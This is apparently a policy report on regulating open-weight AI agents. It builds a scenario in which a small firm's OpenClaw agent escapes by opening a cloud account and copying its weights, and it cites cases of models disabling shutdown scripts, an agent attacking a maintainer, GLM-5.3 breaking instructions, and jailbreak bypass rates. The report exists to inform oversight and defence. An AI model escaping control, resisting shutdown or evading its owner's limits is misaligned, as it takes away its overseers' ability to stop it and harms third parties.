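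Regulation based on a spending threshold would be harder to extend to individuals. The five-person firm spent $42 on fine-tuning, and any threshold low enough to include it would include almost everyone who uses AI. OpenClaw itself would probably be exempt. In February 2026 its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Such a law would cover agents he built at OpenAI, but not a foundation that maintains a scaffold and trains no models.

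Ball and Ramakrishnan favor exempting small companies because this spares startups and lets regulators concentrate on the frontier. They also argue that users can rarely detect or correct a model's hidden tendencies, so rules on use would burden many harmless businesses without addressing the most worrying risks. This is convincing when the danger comes from the model's weights, but less so when it comes from the permissions users give it. MJ Rathbun's owner could have read the blog post before it went online, even though inspecting the models wouldn't have revealed a dangerous tendency. Similarly, the firm's five employees can decide whether to give the model a payment card, even though they can't see how the original developer trained it.

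They concede that their approach may not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They think governments should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which would limit the damage from an escaped agent but wouldn't help its owner find it.

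Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote this in July 2025, thinking mainly of people who might use AI to make biological weapons. The replication tests on small open models suggest that the gap they left now matters for loss of control too.

### Hosted and local models

When a scaffold uses a hosted model, the model's provider receives every prompt, including the agent's instructions and the results of its earlier actions. The provider can look for dangerous behaviour, refuse a request or close the account. If it closes the account, the scaffold's timers keep running, but the agent can't decide what to do next unless it has another model.

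An agent that loses access to one model often has another. OpenClaw lets owners list backup models, which the scaffold can use when the first one fails. If an owner lists a hosted model first and a local one second, a provider that cuts off a misbehaving agent might move it onto a model that only the owner can monitor.

NVIDIA explains that when an owner runs an open model locally, no data leaves the machine unless the owner connects outside services. The model's developer therefore never sees the requests and cannot refuse them. Shambaugh notes on The Shamblog that large laboratories' safety filters won't help with open models on personal computers. He wants agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, and platforms to be required to enforce this.

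The copy at the second cloud company has its own weights, so the five-person firm could not stop it by cancelling an access key. On OpenClaw's default schedule, the copy would keep activating 48 times a day. The firm could cancel the payment card, but the copy might run until the second cloud company noticed the unpaid bill. If the firm's agent had instead used a hosted model through the firm's account, the copy would have needed the firm's access key. The firm could then have cut off the copy by cancelling the key, even without knowing where the copy was, unless the agent had also opened its own account with a model provider.

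## Duties on deployers: the GovAI proposal and the EU's high-risk rules

The five-person firm, not the model's developer, gave its agent a payment card, passwords and permission to run commands, so lawmakers could put duties on the firm itself. The most detailed proposal for such duties applies to people who modify models. The duties the EU and Colorado have enacted apply mainly to people who use AI to make sensitive decisions.

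### The GovAI proposal

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out the options for regulating people who modify someone else's model. Its definition of a downstream developer includes anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model or adds a scaffold to it, and the firm does both. The definition excludes people who use a model without modifying it, so it might not cover someone who installs OpenClaw and keeps the default settings.

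Williams and colleagues worry that modifying a model can make it more capable or weaken its safeguards. They concede that verifiable cases of concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

They give several reasons direct regulation would be difficult. There are many downstream developers, ranging from hobbyists to multinationals, and a rule that suits a bank may not suit a student. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, and by February 2026 it had almost three times as many. Many downstream developers know little about how the original developer trained the model, which makes it harder for them to notice a broken safeguard. Small companies also find compliance disproportionately expensive, and some would leave the market or ignore the law. Regulators would have less time for each case, and there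 may be too few experts to prepare good safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance. They say governments that regulate original developers should also require them to plan for later modifications. In their view, governments should regulate downstream developers directly only if modified models cause enough harm despite these measures.

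Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers could vet customers, monitor fine-tuning, or block any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. They acknowledge that many of their suggestions are impractical for open models. The developer of the firm's model could still test likely modifications, leave a safety margin for them and warn users about dangerous ones.

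If direct regulation became necessary, the paper would use three questions to decide who is covered:

1. Is the original model already regulated?
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk?

Reasons under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in dangerous capabilities or heavy use of compute. A modifier that met the first condition and either of the others would have to register with an authority. It would also have to show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

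The firm would probably be exempt. Its original model is regulated in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California and New York. Even in the EU, the firm didn't knowingly change any safeguards, spent only $42 on computing and received no warning. The test is reasonable for deliberate tampering, but it misses cases where someone weakens safeguards by accident. Regulators could improve it by listing the power to spend money as a warning sign, since the paper already counts scaffolds as modifications.

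### Deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems separately from general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

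Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems several duties. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out;
- monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them;
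- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authority.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that people can always shut an agent down.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Systems already in use when the rules start will generally be covered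 only if their design later changes significantly.

Whatever they use AI for, deployers must already support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. The European Parliament and Council weakened this from a duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Good training might have taught the firm's employees not to give an agent an unrestricted payment card, but the Act doesn't forbid giving it one.

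### General-purpose agents and the high-risk list

Annex III classifies systems by their use, but the risk of losing control depends more on what a system can access. The five-person firm's agent handles invoices and customer emails, which are not on the list. If the firm also used it to screen job applicants, it would become high-risk. An agent with a budget, a command line and internet access may therefore be subject to none of the high-risk duties, all of which apply to a program that can only rank CVs.

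The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would classify some general-purpose agents as high-risk. A system would qualify if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't change the classification if the advertising promoted those uses. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the draft also treats components that jointly influence a listed decision as one system, so companies couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

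This could matter a great deal for companies that sell agents, but less for the firm, which built its agent for its own use. The firm is therefore both the system's provider and its deployer, and it can truthfully describe the agent as an invoice assistant. The guidelines are also not binding.

The rules cover individuals even less, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Jack Luo, the student whose OpenClaw agent created a dating profile for him, would have had no deployer duties even if dating were on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The same probably applies to the anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer, because the owner described the project as a social experiment.

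The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the areas already listed, such as employment. The European Parliament and the member states would probably have to amend the Act to create a category for agents that can spend money or rent servers.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado nearly had a much broader deployer law. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. The state replaced the act before it took effect, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

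The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what role the technology played and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

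Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, exempt companies with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Colorado's legislators were therefore willing to regulate even a five-person firm if its decisions could deprive somebody of a job or a home. But the law excludes routine work such as sorting customer enquiries, and none of its duties involves keeping an agent under control.

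Colorado can't enforce the law for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a court order suspending enforcement also covers the act's replacement. According to LawFuel, the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides a request that xAI will file once the state finishes its detailed rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

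Enforcement may be light once it starts. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before facing penalties of up to $20,000. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", so a firm that carelessly gave an agent too much access would be unlikely to attract attention.

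### Liability for harm

Liability law doesn't depend on a list of uses. Williams and colleagues note that it can deal with risks nobody foresaw, but that injured people may struggle to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes much of that problem. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026.

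The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

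Because that test doesn't depend on compute, $42 of fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification. A court might instead treat the firm's agent as a new product with the open model as a component. The firm could still be liable, even though it has never sold its agent, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. A business that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. The exclusion could therefore leave the business responsible for faults in a model it didn't train and can't fully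 inspect.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. If the firm's escaped agent broke into someone's home computer and erased family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. Another company whose server the agent broke into would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, as would a cloud company with an unpaid bill.

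Liability also deters a small firm less than a large one, because a firm with few assets can't pay for very large losses. Compulsory insurance could help, especially if insurers charged less for agents with spending limits. But insurers would need to know how often agents escape, and nobody has reliable figures.

### Identifiers, registration and shutdown

Other proposals would make agents easier to trace or stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier sent with an agent's requests shows the recipient that they come from an agent, and can also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. When people run agents on their own machines, the companies that supply computing power or other services could require the agents to have identifiers.

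An identifier would have helped Scott Shambaugh find MJ Rathbun's owner, and it could have led the second cloud company to the five-person firm. But an escaped agent might drop its identifier or use a human employee's details. The system would work only if service providers could recognise unidentified agents and refuse to serve them.

Under the registration scheme that Williams and colleagues propose, an authority would learn who had modified a model, how, and for what purpose. Officials would have someone to contact in an emergency and a better idea of how many downstream developers exist, but they wouldn't know where unregistered copies were running.

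*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) recommends that users always be able to withdraw particular powers from an agent, such as access to money, or shut it down altogether. Lawmakers could make these practices compulsory, but they would need to define shutdown carefully, because stopping a single run may not stop the agent. A useful duty would cover the current run, any scheduled jobs, the agent's passwords and payment methods, and any copies it had made.

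### What the five-person firm could afford

Suppose all these duties applied to the firm. The estimates below are rough, but they suggest that most of the duties would be affordable.

| Duty | Likely cost to the firm | Value after the agent has escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve purchases and new accounts | 10 minutes a day | Could block further payments from the firm's card |
| Keep logs for six months | Less than $1 a month for storage | Could reveal which cloud company has the copy |
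| Test whether the fine-tuned model obeys orders to stop | About $4,200 | None |
| Register the model or agent | A few hours | Gives officials a contact |
| Use an agent identifier | Small, if a common standard exists | Could lead the cloud company to the firm |
| Report an escape | A few hours | Officials could contact the cloud company |

How much time oversight takes depends heavily on what the law requires people to check. If an agent asked for approval five times a day, each time for a purchase or a new account, and each request took two minutes to consider, an employee would spend 10 minutes a day on them. If the agent carried out 10 tasks a day with 300 actions each, and someone spent 10 seconds checking every action, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day. Few small firms could afford that, and the reviewer would probably stop concentrating.

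Logs are cheap to store because text takes up little space. An agent that processed 50 million tokens a day would produce about 200 megabytes of text a day, or about 36 gigabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about 72 cents a month. The firm should keep the logs somewhere the agent can't alter them.

Testing is the most expensive item. Detecting a rare failure to stop takes about 600 tests. If each test used 50 million tokens and cost $7, the total would be $4,200, which is 100 times the cost of the fine-tuning. Shorter tests would be much cheaper but might miss problems that appear only late in a long task.

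The approval duty is the only one that would probably have prevented the escape, because the agent had to open an account before it could copy itself. The bank or card company would have to enforce it, since the agent could ignore an instruction to ask first. The firm could also keep the model on a separate machine, where the agent could send it requests but not read its weights. That would protect the firm's derivative, but the original model is public, so an agent with a budget could rent a server and download the original there.

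If the firm neglected these duties, probably nobody outside it would notice until something went wrong. It uses the agent internally, so it has no customers who might complain. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most deployers, and they would probably learn about an escape from a cloud company or a victim. The maximum fine would also be modest. A small company that breaches its deployer duties can be fined up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so with a turnover of €1 million, the firm could be fined at most €30,000.

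Weak enforcement is a bigger problem with reckless owners than with firms like this one. Its employees meant no harm and might well have followed a clear rule about payment cards if they had known of one.

Reporting an escape would help only if the report came quickly. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. By then, a copy with $1,000 to spend would probably have run out of money or found another source of funds. The escape might not count as a serious incident if nobody was hurt and no property was badly damaged. A better rule would require the firm to report within hours of discovering that it couldn't stop its agent, whether or not the agent had done any harm.

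### Burdens on small firms

Business groups object that rules like these cost too much. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its detailed rules would cost businesses, and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaint about the missing estimate is fair, because even a cheap duty adds up when it applies to hundreds of thousands of companies, and most of their agents will never cause trouble.

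The obvious answer, exempting small firms, is flawed because a firm's size is a poor guide to the danger of its agent, just as California's working group found size to be a poor guide to the danger of models. Williams and colleagues include the number of employees among the criteria lawmakers could use, and argue that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people.

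Duties could instead depend on an agent's permissions. An agent that can only read documents and write drafts would need no special rules. One that can run commands on an isolated machine might need logs. The strictest duties, including a tested shutdown procedure and rapid reporting, would apply to agents that can spend money, open accounts or rent computing power without a person's approval. This would give deployers a legal incentive to follow Stix and colleagues' advice to grant only the permissions a task requires.

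An owner can easily check an agent's permissions, but a regulator would have difficulty seeing them. Permissions can also be broader than they look, since an agent with browser access may be able to use a payment card saved in the browser. Because OpenClaw's defaults are permissive, a strict rule might cover a large share of its users, including many hobbyists.

Most of them could avoid the strictest duties by changing a few settings. If the five-person firm had set its card to require an employee's approval for every new merchant, its agent would have fallen outside the strictest category and couldn't have paid the second cloud company without somebody noticing.

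## Duties on hosting platforms: model repositories and inference hosts

The second cloud company could have stopped the five-person firm's escaped agent by switching off one machine. Far fewer companies store or run AI models for others than use them, so lawmakers who doubt that thousands of small deployers would follow a rule could put duties on those hosts instead.

A repository, such as Hugging Face or Alibaba's ModelScope, stores model files for people to download. An inference host runs models on its own machines and answers customers' requests. A cloud company rents out machines on which customers can run models themselves. Some companies do more than one of these, such as Hugging Face, which also runs models for paying customers.

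| Platform | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Uploaded files, documentation and downloads | Further downloads |
| Inference host | Accounts, requests and responses | A single request or a whole account |
| Cloud company | Accounts, payments, rented machines and the amount of network traffic | A machine or a whole account |

An inference host can monitor an agent as it runs. If a five-person firm instead rents chips and runs the model itself, its cloud company wouldn't normally see the agent's prompts.

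### What repositories do now

Hugging Face bans some content, such as malware, under its own rules and removes models that break them. Uploaders can also "gate" a model, requiring people to share their contact details and accept conditions before they download it.

The law places few duties on model repositories. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company that uploads a general-purpose model, not the repository that hosts it, as the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and leave it up. But they have no general duty to search for it, and a model isn't illegal just because it sometimes fails to follow its owner's instructions. California's and New York's frontier AI laws give repositories no duties for storing other people's models.

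Repositories therefore rely heavily on what uploaders write. A model usually has a licence and a model card, a page that can describe its training, abilities and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4%, all Google Gemma models, had a separate use policy. Standard open-source licences leave almost no room for such rules. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants broad rights whatever the user's purpose.

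Restrictions on use are also hard to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), which analysed the licences of 1,704,180 models, argues that new tools are needed to track whether people follow these restrictions. In December 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) identified no developer that had gone to court to enforce them, even where there was clear evidence of misuse.

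The next user of a model often never sees the restrictions in its licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from models to the applications that people built with them. Licences written for AI models, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, carried over in only 4.2% of cases. The paper recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of a model's sources. It also advises developers who need their licence terms followed to use contracts or gated access.

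### Use restrictions in modified models

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly restrictions disappear as people modify models. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They used tags, model cards and repository names to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and another derived from it.

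They then wrote a program to find licences that restrict harmful uses, such as malware or surveillance, and checked it against 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all the licences that contained them. This left 1,916 original models with restrictions and 133,812 descendants made from them through at most ten successive modifications, such as fine-tuning or compression.

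The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

where h is the number of steps from the original model. On this curve, about 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether outsiders could work out from public information which restrictions apply to a model. Outsiders cannot do this if the model has no usable licence information, and often cannot if one of its ancestors has none. They could do it for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share falls below 20% there. The restrictions may still be legally binding even when outsiders cannot identify them.

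Python software packages didn't show the same collapse. Their licence restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable form. Fine-tuning a model copies its abilities into the new weights, but somebody has to copy the licence information by hand.

They also simulated rules that a repository could adopt. Under two rules, a model with no licence information inherited the terms of its ancestors. Neither moved the horizon when applied to fewer than half of the models with missing information, partly because many model families have no stated terms to inherit. A third rule required a declaration for every model, with restrictive terms as the default where there was nothing to inherit. This rule moved the horizon to 8.5 steps on average when applied to half of the models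 with missing information, and to 19.8 when applied to three quarters.

The losses in the first few steps matter more than the exact horizon because most modified models are within those steps. The study covers only one repository and only restrictions on use. A safety warning, such as advice not to run a model without a spending limit, would probably disappear too, since it would be on the same model card. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure that, and even a warning that remained would help only owners who read it.

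### China's framework for open-source communities

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 advises open-source communities and model developers to work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and assigning security duties. Version 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to the interviewer in a Chinese television programme republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

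TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a prominent concern. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts and others that broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. The framework grades risk partly by what people use a system for and how widely, so a model trained with little compute could still rank as high-risk.

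The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, said in the television interview that regulators could still use it to assess the companies they supervise. ModelScope therefore has a reason to follow it. Chinese law already requires online services to remove prohibited content and verify the identity of people who publish. Hugging Face, an American company, has much less reason to follow the framework.

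Better disclosure could have helped the five-person firm choose a model and set it up safely, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the escaped copy.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added it to the AI Act through the same amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

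The ban has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to a lone developer selling an app built on a small image model as well as to a large company, and to businesses that use such an app. Someone who runs one at home for private purposes generally has no deployer duties under the Act, so their conduct is left to national criminal law. It is less clear whether the ban covers repositories, because it applies to supplying or using AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as a system. But the Digital Services Act gives platforms good reason to remove an illegal app once someone reports it.

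The ban shows that lawmakers are willing to regulate small models when they can describe the harm precisely, which is harder for loss of control. An official can look at an image and ask whether it shows a real person who didn't consent, but a tendency to escape is a probability that depends on the agent's task, scaffold and permissions. A model might obey 199 orders to stop and ignore the next one. Lawmakers also can't sensibly ban the abilities involved, since many businesses want an agent that can open accounts and start servers.

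A ban could instead cover an action or a purpose. For example, the law could prohibit supplying software designed to keep an agent running after its owner tries to stop it. Repositories could recognise some of this software from its description, as they can with many nudification apps. Such a rule would help against people who deliberately build uncontrollable agents, but it would not cover the five-person firm, which built its agent to handle invoices.

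### Controls at inference hosts

Inference hosts can do more than repositories because they see models in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to govern AI while it runs. Six monitor what a system does, seven help verify that information, and seven restrict or stop the system. For fifteen of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products.

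Ansari also rated how well each control would work against 12 kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold. The table gives the ratings for five controls that could help with a runaway agent, leaving out adversaries to whom the control doesn't apply.

| Control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
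|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying accounts and tracing requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limiting how fast a customer can send requests | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Requiring permission for an agent's actions | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Authorising tools and isolating them | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Switching off a running system | 2 | 5 | 2 |

None of the 20 is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, because such a deployer could run its own data centre and report whatever it liked. This gap matters for international agreements, but much less for a small firm that wants its agent to stop.

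A strong argument for giving duties to hosts is that controls on the platform can persist after fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, such as its trained refusals. The five-person firm's $42 of fine-tuning may have weakened its model's refusals, but it could not have affected a host's power to suspend an account.

The ratings probably overstate how strong controls are across the industry. They are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, and a small company that hosts open models may not have the same controls. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. None of the four roles quite describes an agent that opens an account without its owner's knowledge. It would look like an ordinary customer to the host, and Ansari finds that the controls work best against customers of low or medium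 capability.

### Customer checks by compute providers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Ansari discusses Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require companies that supply computing power for advanced AI to do similar checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version for the foreign customers of US cloud companies, but it hadn't finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended.

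These checks work best for large training runs, in which a few identifiable customers rent many chips for a long time. Companies that run models handle a far larger number of small requests, many of them from software. The major providers already authenticate accounts and keep records, although Ansari notes that this falls short of full identity checks. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90. Anthropic collects identity documents in some cases.

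Even a full identity check might not have stopped the five-person firm's agent. The agent had the firm's payment card and access to its emails, so it could have entered the firm's real name and address. A better check would confirm that a person at the firm wanted the account, for example by phoning the number in a business register. If a cloud company opened 1,000 business accounts a day and each call took five minutes, the calls would take about 83 staff hours a day, the work of roughly ten employees. The company could reduce the number of calls by phoning only customers who want to rent chips powerful enough to run large models.

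### Objections to platform duties

Copies of a model can stay online after a repository removes it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reports that Meta sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial repositories hosting its Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests. Export law does little to stop these copies because it generally exempts published weights. Removal can still reduce casual use, since a five-person firm, for example, would probably choose another model before looking for a banned one on a file-sharing site.

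Platforms also can't see models that people run on their own machines. This gap is bigger for small models than for large ones. A small model that can copy itself, such as Qwen3.6-27B, fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, whereas the firm's larger model needs server chips that most small firms would rent. Decentralised networks, which pool many people's computers, may have no host to switch a model off.

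Privacy is a strong objection to monitoring by hosts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. A hospital that rents chips to keep patient records confidential wouldn't want the cloud company reading its prompts. Lawmakers could avoid most of this conflict by basing duties on accounts and payments, since a cloud company can suspend a machine without reading what is on it. But the company would then usually need a complaint to learn that an agent was out of control.

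Platforms may also remove too much, especially if the law penalises them only for what they leave up. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned singing model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited an underlying project's licence, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face also redacted the record of the removal request and restored part of it only after press coverage. A duty to remove models "prone to loss of control" would be even vaguer than that licence, so a cautious repository might delete the misaligned models that researchers such as Betley and colleagues need for their experiments.

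Repositories hold too many models to test them all thoroughly. Hugging Face gained roughly 4,000 public model repositories a day between October 2025 and February 2026, if the counts for the two dates are comparable. At the $4,200 per model that the five-person firm's shutdown tests cost, testing every new model would cost about $17 million a day. Smaller models would cost less to test, but the results still wouldn't show how a model behaves in someone else's scaffold. It would be more reasonable to test only the most popular models and require every uploader to name the parent model and disclose any removal of safeguards.

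### The five-person firm's platforms

Under these duties, the repository would have shown the firm a safety warning and shutdown instructions before the download. If it had kept the firm's contact details, it could also have told the firm about any corrected weights. The repository could not have examined the derivative, because the firm never uploaded it.

The first cloud company could have noticed when the agent copied at least 100 gigabytes of weights to another network. Companies often move files of that size for ordinary reasons, so blocking every such transfer would be very disruptive. An automatic message to the customer would cost little, and it might have alerted the firm within minutes, provided it went to an employee's phone and not to an inbox the agent managed.

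The firm could also have paid an inference host to run its derivative. The firm's machine would then have held no weights for the agent to copy, and the host could have cut the agent off. The agent could still have rented a server and downloaded the original model from the repository, but a confirmation call from the second cloud company might have prevented that.

Once the copy was running, the firm would have needed the second cloud company's help to stop it. The firm could probably have found that company's name on the payment card statement. But the agent had opened the account and chosen the password, and a support desk may reasonably refuse to close an account for someone who can't log in. Lawmakers could require cloud companies to run an emergency line and suspend a machine within, say, four hours of a cardholder proving that they hadn't authorised the account. Two chips cost $5 to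 $8 an hour, so running a copy for that long would cost $20 to $32.

The company should suspend the machine without deleting its contents, in case the report is false or investigators need the agent's records. The firm should cancel the card before it calls, or the copy could use those four hours to open an account with a third company.

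## Conditions on releasing open models: GLM-5.3 and SB 1047

Once an open-weight model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Before then, the developer can delay the release, test the model again or keep it on its own servers, so some proposals attach conditions to the release. The Chinese company Z.AI set its own conditions for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. California's legislature tried to impose conditions by law in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill.

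### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Selected security partners tested it first in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI then widened access through its own servers before releasing the weights. It announced that the weights were available to download on August 28, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), although noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to August 25.

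In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI says Z.ai is, to their knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI isn't neutral, since it wrote its framework for open models with Z.ai.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders can't judge the effect of delaying the release by two weeks. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can try to undo the training. Z.AI's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 benchmarks. Three of them measure hacking, but none measures whether the model respects restrictions or lets people stop it.

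According to the card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Further training alone raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning real security flaws into attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The delay therefore withheld only the results of that training. A group with similar skills and computing power could have tried to make the same improvement using the public GLM-5.2 weights.

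Tests after the release showed that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the security company Irregular had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated cyberattacks and completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

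Those results are about misuse, but another of Irregular's tests is more relevant to loss of control. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code it remembered from training to reach correct answers, even though the researchers had told it not to. Reciting code does little harm in itself, and breaking this rule is very different from resisting shutdown. But the result is a good reason to check whether the model would respect a spending limit. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

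### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of how to release a risky open model. Their framework assigns models to three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
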